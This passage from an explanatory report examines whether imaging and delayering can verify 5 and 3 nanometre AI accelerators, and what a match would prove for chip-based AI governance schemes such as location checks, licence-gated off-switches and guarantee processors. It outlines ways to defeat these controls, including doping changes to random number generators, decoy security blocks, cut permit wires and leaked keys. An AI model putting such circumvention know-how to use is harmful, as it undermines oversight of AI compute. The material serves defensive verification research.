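| Finest N3E wire, 11.5 nm | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fin, about 6 nm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gate oxide, 0.9 nm | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two X-ray methods that can image a flat piece of chip cannot resolve the finest wires at N5 or N3E. Laminography would need a resolution of about 3.8 nanometres to fit three resolution elements across an N3E wire. By the fourth-power rule, reaching that resolution would take about 600 times as many photons for the same volume. The pillar scan can resolve the wires at both nodes, with little margin at N3E. Electron microscopes can use pixels smaller than 5 nanometres, though scanning then takes longer, so resolution is not their main problem.

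A scan needs enough elements across a via's depth as well as its width. If a via at N5 is a cube 14 nanometres wide, a pillar scan at 4 nanometres fits about 43 elements inside the via. At 19 nanometres, the via fills about 40 percent of one element and shows up, at best, as a slightly denser spot.

An inspector with the layout file might still learn something from that spot. The file lists where each via should be, so the inspector only has to decide whether the density there is higher than it would be without one. This is easier than finding an unknown via, but it needs low noise and accurate alignment. It also needs good depth resolution, because the via touches metal above and below. Laminography is weakest in depth, and *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* describes even its most detailed reconstruction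 as ambiguous in that direction.

### Wires and vias on real chips

Wires get wider and sparser towards the top of a chip, and N3E has 15 metal layers, according to Jones. At a resolution of 19 nanometres, laminography puts three resolution elements across any wire at least 57 nanometres wide, so it should be able to trace layers with a pitch above about 110 nanometres. Holler's team has made this kind of image of a 16 nanometre chip, over a disc 40 micrometres across. The NIST instrument would need wires about 230 nanometres wide to put three elements across them.

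Researchers have imaged the lowest wiring at two nodes close to 5 nanometres. On a 10 nanometre chip, DiBattista's team imaged the three lowest metal layers over small areas. On a 7 nanometre chip, the Swiss team imaged everything from the large upper wires to the transistors, in a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide. The pillar's area is about one forty-millionth that of an accelerator chip.

DiBattista and colleagues write that the features of interest are often too small and buried under too many layers for X-ray techniques. The Swiss image, published the year before, shows that X-ray imaging can resolve such features in a small pillar. The objection still holds for a flat die, which the highest-resolution X-ray method has not imaged.

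Kim's team showed that delayering at 5 nanometres is possible, at least over small areas, but the tolerances for a whole accelerator are severe. Across a die 28 millimetres wide, a tilt of less than 0.00006 degrees would put one side a 28 nanometre layer deeper than the other. That tolerance is nearly seven times stricter than for a 65 nanometre layer on a 10 millimetre die. Patel's team milled its 45 nanometre chip about 50 nanometres at a time, and one such step would remove an entire 28 nanometre layer and cut into the next.

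The rules for interpreting the images may also need to change. Puschner's software recognised filler cells because they have almost no vias. At N5, according to Angstronomics, TSMC separates neighbouring cells with an unused gate and connects that gate to the power wiring through a via. At N7 and N3 it separates them in other ways. A program that treats any via near a filler cell as suspicious might therefore raise many false alarms at N5 unless it allows for these extra vias.

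An image can also show two parts touching when they are electrically separate. At N3B, TSMC covers each gate with an insulating cap, so a contact can overlap the gate without causing a short circuit. WikiChip Fuse reports that misalignments of up to 3 nanometres either way made little difference to leakage. From above, such an overlap could look like a fault. N3E, another "3 nanometre" process, does not use the cap, so the same image of an N3E chip could show a real fault.

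Manufacturers wrap the copper wires at these nodes in a barrier material, because current can push copper atoms out of place and leave gaps. Intel's newer wiring, for example, has a tantalum barrier, then cobalt, then copper. Someone who thinned the barrier could make a chip wear out early without changing the circuit's layout. Levi and Aeppli estimate that telling such materials apart in the finest wires takes a resolution better than 10 nanometres. The pillar scan has reached that resolution, but laminography has not.

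### Fins, gates and dopants

At a resolution of 4 nanometres, N5 fins are easier to count than to measure, because the distance from one fin to the next spans seven resolution elements but the width of a fin spans only one or two. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) calls the earlier X-ray resolution of about 15 nanometres too coarse for modern transistors. The Swiss team's image of the 7 nanometre chip, at 4 nanometre resolution, shows the fins and the gate contacts, according to the IEEE Spectrum caption reproduced in *X-Ray tomography of Transistors in 3D at 4 nm precision* (2024).

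Electron microscopes have also shown fins, as in an image by Vickers and his colleagues of a chip from a process below 10 nanometres. The strongest evidence of accuracy is still the perfect match that Udelhoven and colleagues reported, but their 14 nanometre chip had larger features than an N5 chip.

The number of fins determines how much current a transistor can carry. N3E has cells with one, two or three fins per transistor, and designers can alternate tall and short rows on the same chip. An attacker could slow down one signal path by using a cell with fewer fins, and an inspector could detect that by counting the fins.

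Seeing the layers between the gate and the fin requires a transmission electron microscope. EAG (2020), a materials testing company, cut thin slices from a 7 nanometre chip and resolved pairs of silicon atoms 0.13 nanometres apart. The gate oxide was 0.91 nanometres thick, slightly thicker than the 0.73 nanometres on a 22 nanometre chip. A map of the chemical elements showed a layer of hafnium oxide less than a nanometre thick, and there was a break in the metal gate layer at the tip of the fin. Images this detailed would reveal a change in the gate's materials, but only in the few transistors in each slice.

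X-rays might eventually resolve these layers. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to imaging chips at resolutions below one nanometre and offering this as a service. Getting below one nanometre would take more than the Swiss upgrade, whose extra photons might let a 40-hour scan reach about 1.6 nanometres. A sharper image would also have an even smaller depth of field.

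There is little published evidence on dopants at FinFET nodes. DiBattista's team saw the n-wells on its 10 nanometre chip, a much coarser result than reading the dopants in a single fin. Sugawara's team read the dopants in individual transistors, but at 180 nanometres.

A crude dopant swap might be easier to see in a FinFET than in older transistors. WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC grows the ends of N3E's n-type and p-type transistors in separate steps. The p-type ends usually contain germanium as well as silicon, and a chemical map can show germanium. Turning one type into the other would probably change the material as well as the dopants. A smaller change, such as a lower concentration of the right dopant, would leave the germanium in place.

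### Four papers on FinFETs

Karadağ and colleagues examined which nodes research on recovering circuits from chips has covered. Of the 40 papers that named a node of 500 nanometres or below, most dealt with nodes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four dealt with FinFET nodes of 22 nanometres or below, and none dealt with gate-all-around transistors. They conclude that current nodes "cannot be properly verified".

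Their conclusion may be right, but the count is weak evidence for it. Another 39 papers didn't disclose their node, and some of those may have used FinFET chips. The review also left out technical reports, work that wasn't peer-reviewed, and papers not mainly about netlists, so it would miss some of the best images of modern chips. For the conclusion itself, Karadağ's team cites a 2021 survey by Botero and colleagues, which predates the 4 nanometre X-ray image and the published pictures from the 10 nanometre delayering work.

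However, no one has published a miss rate for chips at 5 or 3 nanometres. The most advanced chips with a published count of missed changes appear to be the 28 nanometre ones in the Bochum test.

### Commercial analyses of 3 nanometre chips

Companies that analyse chips commercially work on much newer nodes than academics do. TechInsights, which sells such analyses to chip makers and patent lawyers, has examined Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor made on TSMC's 3 nm N3B process. Its report, *Apple APL1V02 A17 Pro Processor TSMC 3nm FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*, describes the chip's structure and materials from the transistors up through the wiring, based on scanning and transmission electron microscopy.

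TechInsights' *Apple A17 Pro SoC Small CPU Design Analysis* comes closer to checking a design. Analysts extracted the standard cells that make up 70 percent of a chosen logic area in one processor core, worked out each cell's circuit, and generated layout files for the cells. This is good evidence that a well-equipped laboratory can read the transistors and local wiring of a 3 nanometre cell.

The TechInsights report is much weaker evidence about checking a die. To describe a cell library, analysts need to extract each type of cell only once, and can skip rare types. An inspector has to look at every copy of every cell, including those in the 30 percent of the area that the report leaves out, because a Trojan may need only one gate. The inspector would also need to trace the wiring between cells. TechInsights' product summary doesn't give an error rate, and the company had no design file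 from Apple to compare with its results.

An inspector could still use the reports' pictures of each type of cell on a genuine chip as independent references, instead of trusting copies from the chip under inspection. The reports also show which libraries a designer has used where. On Apple's M4, for example, TechInsights' *Introducing TSMC N3E* describes a high-performance library in one set of processor cores and a denser one in the other cores and the graphics processor.

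TechInsights has also analysed gate-all-around chips, which do not appear in any of the academic papers that Karadağ's team counted. Its *MicroBT KF1978E ASIC Miner Samsung SF3E GAA Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* covers a cryptocurrency mining chip that Samsung made on its first 3 nanometre process. *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) reports electrical measurements of both types of transistor in the cores of a processor made on Intel's 18A process. These measurements cover only a handful of the chip's billions of transistors, but they can help check doping, which images show poorly, because a transistor with the wrong dopants conducts differently.

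### What firms and agencies may keep to themselves

Published work sets only a lower limit on what is possible. TechInsights offers full circuit extraction for FinFET and gate-all-around chips and says it can take several months (*Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*). It does not say how large a circuit it can extract in that time, and its customers, who pay for the results, have little reason to publish them.

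Government laboratories may be further ahead. Karadağ and colleagues write that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that the methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance. Most of RAVEN's results are unpublished. A well-funded agency can probably examine a chosen region of a 5 nanometre chip, since a commercial laboratory already does similar work at 3 nanometres.

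Checking a whole accelerator would be harder, because an agency with dozens of multi-beam microscopes would still have to delayer the die evenly and sort through the false alarms. No published source shows that anyone has done this at any FinFET node, perhaps because the work is secret or because it is difficult. Either way, an outside buyer cannot rely on an ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

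### Gate-all-around transistors and power from the back

The next nodes will change the shapes inside a chip more than the sizes. At 2 nanometres the metal pitch is about 22 nanometres, compared with 23 at N3E, so inspecting the wires takes almost the same resolution. Accelerators on TSMC's 3 nanometre processes still use FinFETs, and Counterpoint Research's *Apple M5 Pro Chip Teardown Analysis* confirms that N3P, a later version, uses them too.

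In the gate-all-around transistors that follow, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets. Intel's 18A process has four in each stack. From above or below, the nearest sheet hides the others, so a flat image can show the outline of the stack but not the number of sheets. To count them, an inspector would need a cross-section or a three-dimensional image, but laminography is blurriest in the vertical direction, in which the sheets are stacked.

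The sheets also give an attacker finer control over a transistor's strength. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology to Phones* explains that designers can adjust a transistor by changing the dimensions of its sheets, whereas a FinFET's strength depends largely on a whole number of fins. Removing one of two fins is a large change that an inspector can find by counting. Narrowing a 30-nanometre-wide sheet by 10 percent changes its width by only 3 nanometres, which is less than one element in the sharpest X-ray image and close to the variation an inspector might expect from ordinary manufacturing.

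Electron ptychography, which uses electrons instead of X-rays, can measure such transistors almost atom by atom. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* reports measurements of prototypes with silicon channels 5 nanometres thick. Only about 60 percent of the silicon atoms in the channel were arranged as they would be in a larger crystal. Images from the work shown by PARADIM (2026), a US materials research facility, reveal hafnium oxide intruding into the channel. The sample was a thin slice of a test structure from early in a process's development, so many defects were expected. The technique can help manufacturers improve a process, but it covers far too little material to search a chip.

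Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip could make inspection harder. In most chips, power enters at the top and passes down through all the wiring layers. On TSMC's 3 nanometre process that path has a resistance of about 550 ohms, according to Jones, who expects back-side power to cut the via resistance more than tenfold. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all announced back-side power for their 2 nanometre generation, and Intel's 18A process already has it. Angstronomics expected TSMC to add it in later versions of its process.

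The Bochum test depended on having no wiring behind the cells. On a chip with power wiring behind the transistors, the inspector would have to strip those metal layers, keeping the surface flat, before seeing any cells. Manufacturers also thin the silicon drastically to put the wiring there, which may remove much of the n-wells that DiBattista's team used to tell the transistor types apart.

Taking the power wires off the front would also help in some ways. Power wires are usually wide, so even the coarser X-ray methods could probably trace them, and the front would have fewer wires among the signals. The chip would still need thinning for X-rays. A circuit this thin needs a supporting piece of silicon, usually bonded to the front, and the inspector would have to grind that down instead.

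## What would a match prove about an AI accelerator?

Companies buy AI accelerators by the thousand without delayering any of them. The people who most want a deeper check hope to use the chips to enforce rules on AI. They propose building in features that report where a chip is, limit how much its owner can use it, or record what it computed. One company designs the chip, another manufactures it, and a rival state may own it, so a government that relied on these features would want evidence that the chips contain them and that nobody has weakened them.

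### Chips that enforce rules

The simplest feature is a location check, in which a server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends these checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

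Nobody has to look inside the silicon to check whether an AI chip has been diverted to a forbidden country. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for that check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version that accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The inspections it lists are audits of the customer's site. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made its location checks mandatory for cloud providers outside the United States, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

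More ambitious proposals do call for imaging. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes an accelerator that stops working without regular permission. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control some simple but essential operation, such as routing data. Each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
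2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to an authority such as a regulator.
3. The authority signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

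A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. An owner who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie recommends guarding against tampering at the factory by auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips. The paper doesn't give a sample size, a method or the time this would take.

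In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor the accelerator's work and sign statements about it, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. They want the processor's design to be open source, so that outsiders can study it and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest a check without imaging: buy three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and take a majority vote. That would expose a Trojan that made one processor give wrong answers, although it also gives a saboteur more processors to compromise.

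The hardest case is an international agreement under which a government has to trust features on a rival's chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) imagine chips that run only approved system software and sign records of how their owners trained each model. The paper also gives the fullest account of inspection. Inspectors would delayer and scan a random sample of chips to show that the silicon matches the claimed layout, then show that the layout matches the claimed netlist, with no analogue circuitry added.

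Baker and colleagues call these steps technically ambitious. They are reassured by the chip industry's established reverse-engineering methods, but the published successes with those methods at recent nodes cover selected regions, not whole accelerators.

### Firmware, keys and fuses

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licensing scheme that existing chips could potentially support within a year, with no new circuitry. An H100 would have the same wiring with or without the scheme installed, so it would match the layout file either way.

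A chip can measure its own firmware and sign the result, but Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware may take part in the measurement and hide itself. They suggest delayering and scanning the memory that stores the firmware, if possible only the part that holds the first program to run. This should work for mask ROM, where the foundry builds each bit into the circuit, so the layout file shows what the bits should be. Flash memory stores bits as trapped charge, which an ordinary image of the circuit's shapes doesn't show.

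Petrie puts the authority's public key in mask ROM, so an inspector could read it from the images and confirm that it is correct. But the images can't show who has copies of the matching private key, and a thief with a copy could issue unlimited licences. Similarly, if somebody copied a chip's signing key into another device, that device could answer the location check's pings, and the original chip would still match its design.

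Many keys are unique to one chip, and the manufacturer writes them after the silicon is finished. One of Petrie's alternative blocks stores a 256-bit key in antifuses, tiny insulators that a high voltage permanently turns into conductors. The layout file shows where the antifuses are but not which ones should conduct. Reading them on one chip would not reveal another chip's key. Inspectors shouldn't want secret keys to be easy to read, because the chip's owner could then read them too.

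Two chips made from the same masks can also behave differently because of a single stored setting. Baker and colleagues note, for example, that hardware often has an option to disable secure boot, the feature that restricts a chip to approved system software.

Petrie's off-switch also depends on the doping of its random number generators, which images show poorly. Each nonce has 128 random bits, so a block should almost never repeat one. If every block had the same doping change, like the one Georg Becker's team described, and it left only 32 unpredictable bits, there would be about 4.3 billion possible nonces. Petrie assumes that each chip has about 1,000 blocks and that each block uses two licences a day, so the owner of 10,000 chips would collect 4.3 billion licences in about seven months. After that, the owner would have an old licence for most new nonces. Petrie's generators are of a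 different kind from the one Becker's team altered, so the attack would need adapting. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are difficult to verify, and proposes that some blocks use a stored counter instead.

### Flaws already in the design

A chip that matches its design shares the design's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Flaws like these don't require tampering at the factory, and those in the wiring or mask ROM usually can't be repaired after manufacture.

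Somebody could also plant a flaw during design. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that helps to design the guarantee system and steers it towards an enclosure that a certain kind of laser attack can defeat. An inspector would find exactly the shapes that everybody had agreed on. Petrie's off-switch has a similar risk, since a chip might contain computing paths that no security block controls. The remedy is to audit the layout for such paths, because comparing the chip with the layout doesn't check for them.

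A match is still useful when the designer is the suspect, because it shows that the file describes the chip, and auditors can then search the file with software instead of searching photographs. They would still have to check whether the layout implements the written design. They could rerun the design software and compare the results, but Baker and colleagues note that its output can vary from run to run and that running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

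### The chips nobody opened

Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. In a production run of a million, 10,000 altered chips would be 1 percent. An inspector would have to destroy about 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. At 30,000 dollars each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, the chips alone would cost 9 million dollars. If the inspector had good evidence that one set of masks produced the whole run, a few chips would be enough.

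The sample has to come from the whole run, or a supplier could hold back the altered chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. An inspector could pick identifiers from the registry at random and demand those chips. The registry would also have to be complete, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections of factories to look for unregistered production.

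A chip that was clean when it left the factory can also be altered later, though Petrie argues that rewiring finished chips would be very hard to do at scale, because common ion-beam tools are too coarse for nodes below 7 nanometres and each chip would need thousands of edits. These obstacles are much less of a barrier to an attacker who can change the layout file. If all the security blocks are copies of one layout, one edit to the master copy could alter every block on every chip. Petrie suggests using several different physical layouts of the same circuit, so that an attacker would have to alter each of them.

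### Who has the design file

The designer has the layout file, and the inspector may work for someone the designer doesn't trust. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes leading AI chips as essentially designed by NVIDIA and fabricated by TSMC, so a hardware scheme would depend on very few companies agreeing to take part.

A designer has good reasons to refuse to share the design file. A competitor could use it to learn how the chip works. It also includes circuit blocks from other companies and standard cells from the foundry, which the designer may have no right to share. If the file leaked, an attacker could use it to find the chip's empty space and the wires to reach.

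Refusing to share a chip's design gives limited protection, because an inspector who delayers the chip photographs many of the same shapes, as TechInsights already does commercially. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, and that designers might benefit if customers were more confident in the chips' security.

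The two sides could also make the comparison on a computer that they guard together. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters" like this for checking AI workloads. The inspector's side supplies and secures the machines, and the other side controls what information leaves the building. The same arrangement could be used to compare the designer's file with the inspector's images and report only whether they match. In practice, somebody would have to examine the false alarms, which would mean seeing parts of the layout.

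Without the design file, an inspector can compare chips with each other. Two dies from the same masks should look alike except for dust and ordinary variation, so the comparison could expose an attacker who altered only some of the chips. It would miss a change that the foundry made to all of them. Chips of the same design from a second foundry would help little, because that foundry's cells have different shapes.

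### Checking one square millimetre

A designer might share only the layout of the security circuits. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a hardware security module, a part of the chip dedicated to security. They note that leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's, lack one, so designers would first have to add it. Petrie and Aarne's open-source block would suit this purpose, but its physical layout would still contain the foundry's cells, so publishing the circuit description wouldn't give the inspector the full layout.

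If the block covers 1 square millimetre, it would have room for about 98 million transistors at the H100's average density, enough for about 2,400 of Petrie's security blocks. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor could be larger. Ideally, it could recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. If area grows in proportion to computing power, such a processor would cover about 4 square millimetres of an 800-square-millimetre die.

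The table applies the imaging rates from the earlier tests to 1 square millimetre. It leaves out preparation and computing.

| Method | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-beam electron microscope, 2023 rate | one layer | 37 hours |
| Same | 24 layers | 37 days |
| 331-beam microscope, five seconds per move | 24 layers | about an hour |
| X-ray laminography, 2019 rate | all wiring, at 19 nm | 5.4 years |
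| X-ray laminography, 125 angles | all wiring, with 27 nm voxels | 29 days |
| X-rays at 4 nm, with the gain predicted for the Swiss upgrade | all wiring | 4.4 years |
| NIST laboratory X-rays | six layers, at 77 nm | 3 years |

A whole accelerator die would take 800 times as long as each of these figures. With pixels half as wide, which a 5 nanometre chip would probably need, a single-beam microscope would take five months to image 24 layers. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could strip a separate copy of the chip down to each layer and image all the copies at once. With 24 chips and 24 microscopes, this would take about six days.

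Delayering would also be easier, because the surface could tilt 28 times as much as on a whole accelerator before one side was a full layer deeper than the other. Reviewing the false alarms would take about six hours, as it did for the Bochum team's 28 nanometre chip, which was almost the same size.

Petrie's scattered blocks further reduce the amount of inspection needed, because an attacker would have to disable most of them. If an attacker altered half the blocks on a chip and an inspector recognised only half of the altered ones, examining 20 blocks at random would still give a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that each miss is independent, but a doping change in every block could escape detection all 20 times.

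Even if the block matches its design perfectly, the rest of the chip may not be controlled by it. Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy that is on the chip but not functionally part of it. If the block permits the accelerator to run by sending a single signal, an attacker can cut that wire outside the inspected area and connect the accelerator to a source that always supplies the permitting signal. Petrie's design makes this harder by putting some of the accelerator's essential logic inside each block.

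An attacker could also put a Trojan's circuitry somewhere else on the die. Trippel and colleagues explain that the circuitry would need a wire running to a security-critical wire, or at least close to one. The farther away the circuitry is, the longer that wire must be, and long routes use the upper metal layers. An inspector should therefore image every metal layer above the block, as well as its cells, and check that only the wires in the file cross its edges. Designers can fill the empty space near critical circuits, but Trippel's team analysed more than 60 layouts and found that some of these defences still left thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

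### Memory stacks and the interposer

The discussion so far covers one die, but an accelerator's package contains many. The logic dies usually sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a base layer whose wiring connects them. Several companies may supply these parts, each with its own design files, and another company may assemble them.

Data travelling between the accelerator and its memory crosses the interposer, so an extra circuit there could copy or alter it. The interposer should be easier to check than the accelerator because its wires are wider and it often contains no transistors. If the design has none, any transistor an inspector finds is suspicious.

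A memory stack has several memory dies on top of a base die with control circuits. If each stack has eight memory dies, a package with six stacks has 54 dies to inspect besides the accelerator. The memory cells repeat, so a change among them would stand out, but the base die is ordinary logic. Petrie and Aarne report that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors to future memory, which would give an attacker more circuitry to work with. Petrie suggests putting some security blocks in the stack's logic layers because attackers would find them hard to reach there, though this would also make them hard to inspect.

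The guarantee processor could be a separate small die, or chiplet, in the same package. That would make inspection easier, because the designer could share the chiplet's design file without revealing the accelerator's. The chiplet might also use an older node with larger features, like the 28-nanometre chip on which the Bochum team found every added cell. But Petrie and Aarne note that somebody could divert some accelerators before the assembler added the chiplet. Diverting accelerators without the processor is harder when its design is included in the accelerator's own masks.

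An inspector should take finished packages, not dies straight from the wafer, and X-ray them before opening them. Ordinary commercial X-ray microscopes are too coarse to image the transistors, but they should show an extra die or a rerouted connection between dies. Opening the package with acid and milling would destroy some of that evidence.

Accelerators also work alongside processors and network chips that an inspector may not have examined. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which unmodified accelerators exchange data with malicious chips that keep no records. They suggest that each chip require a signed certificate from the others in its cluster.
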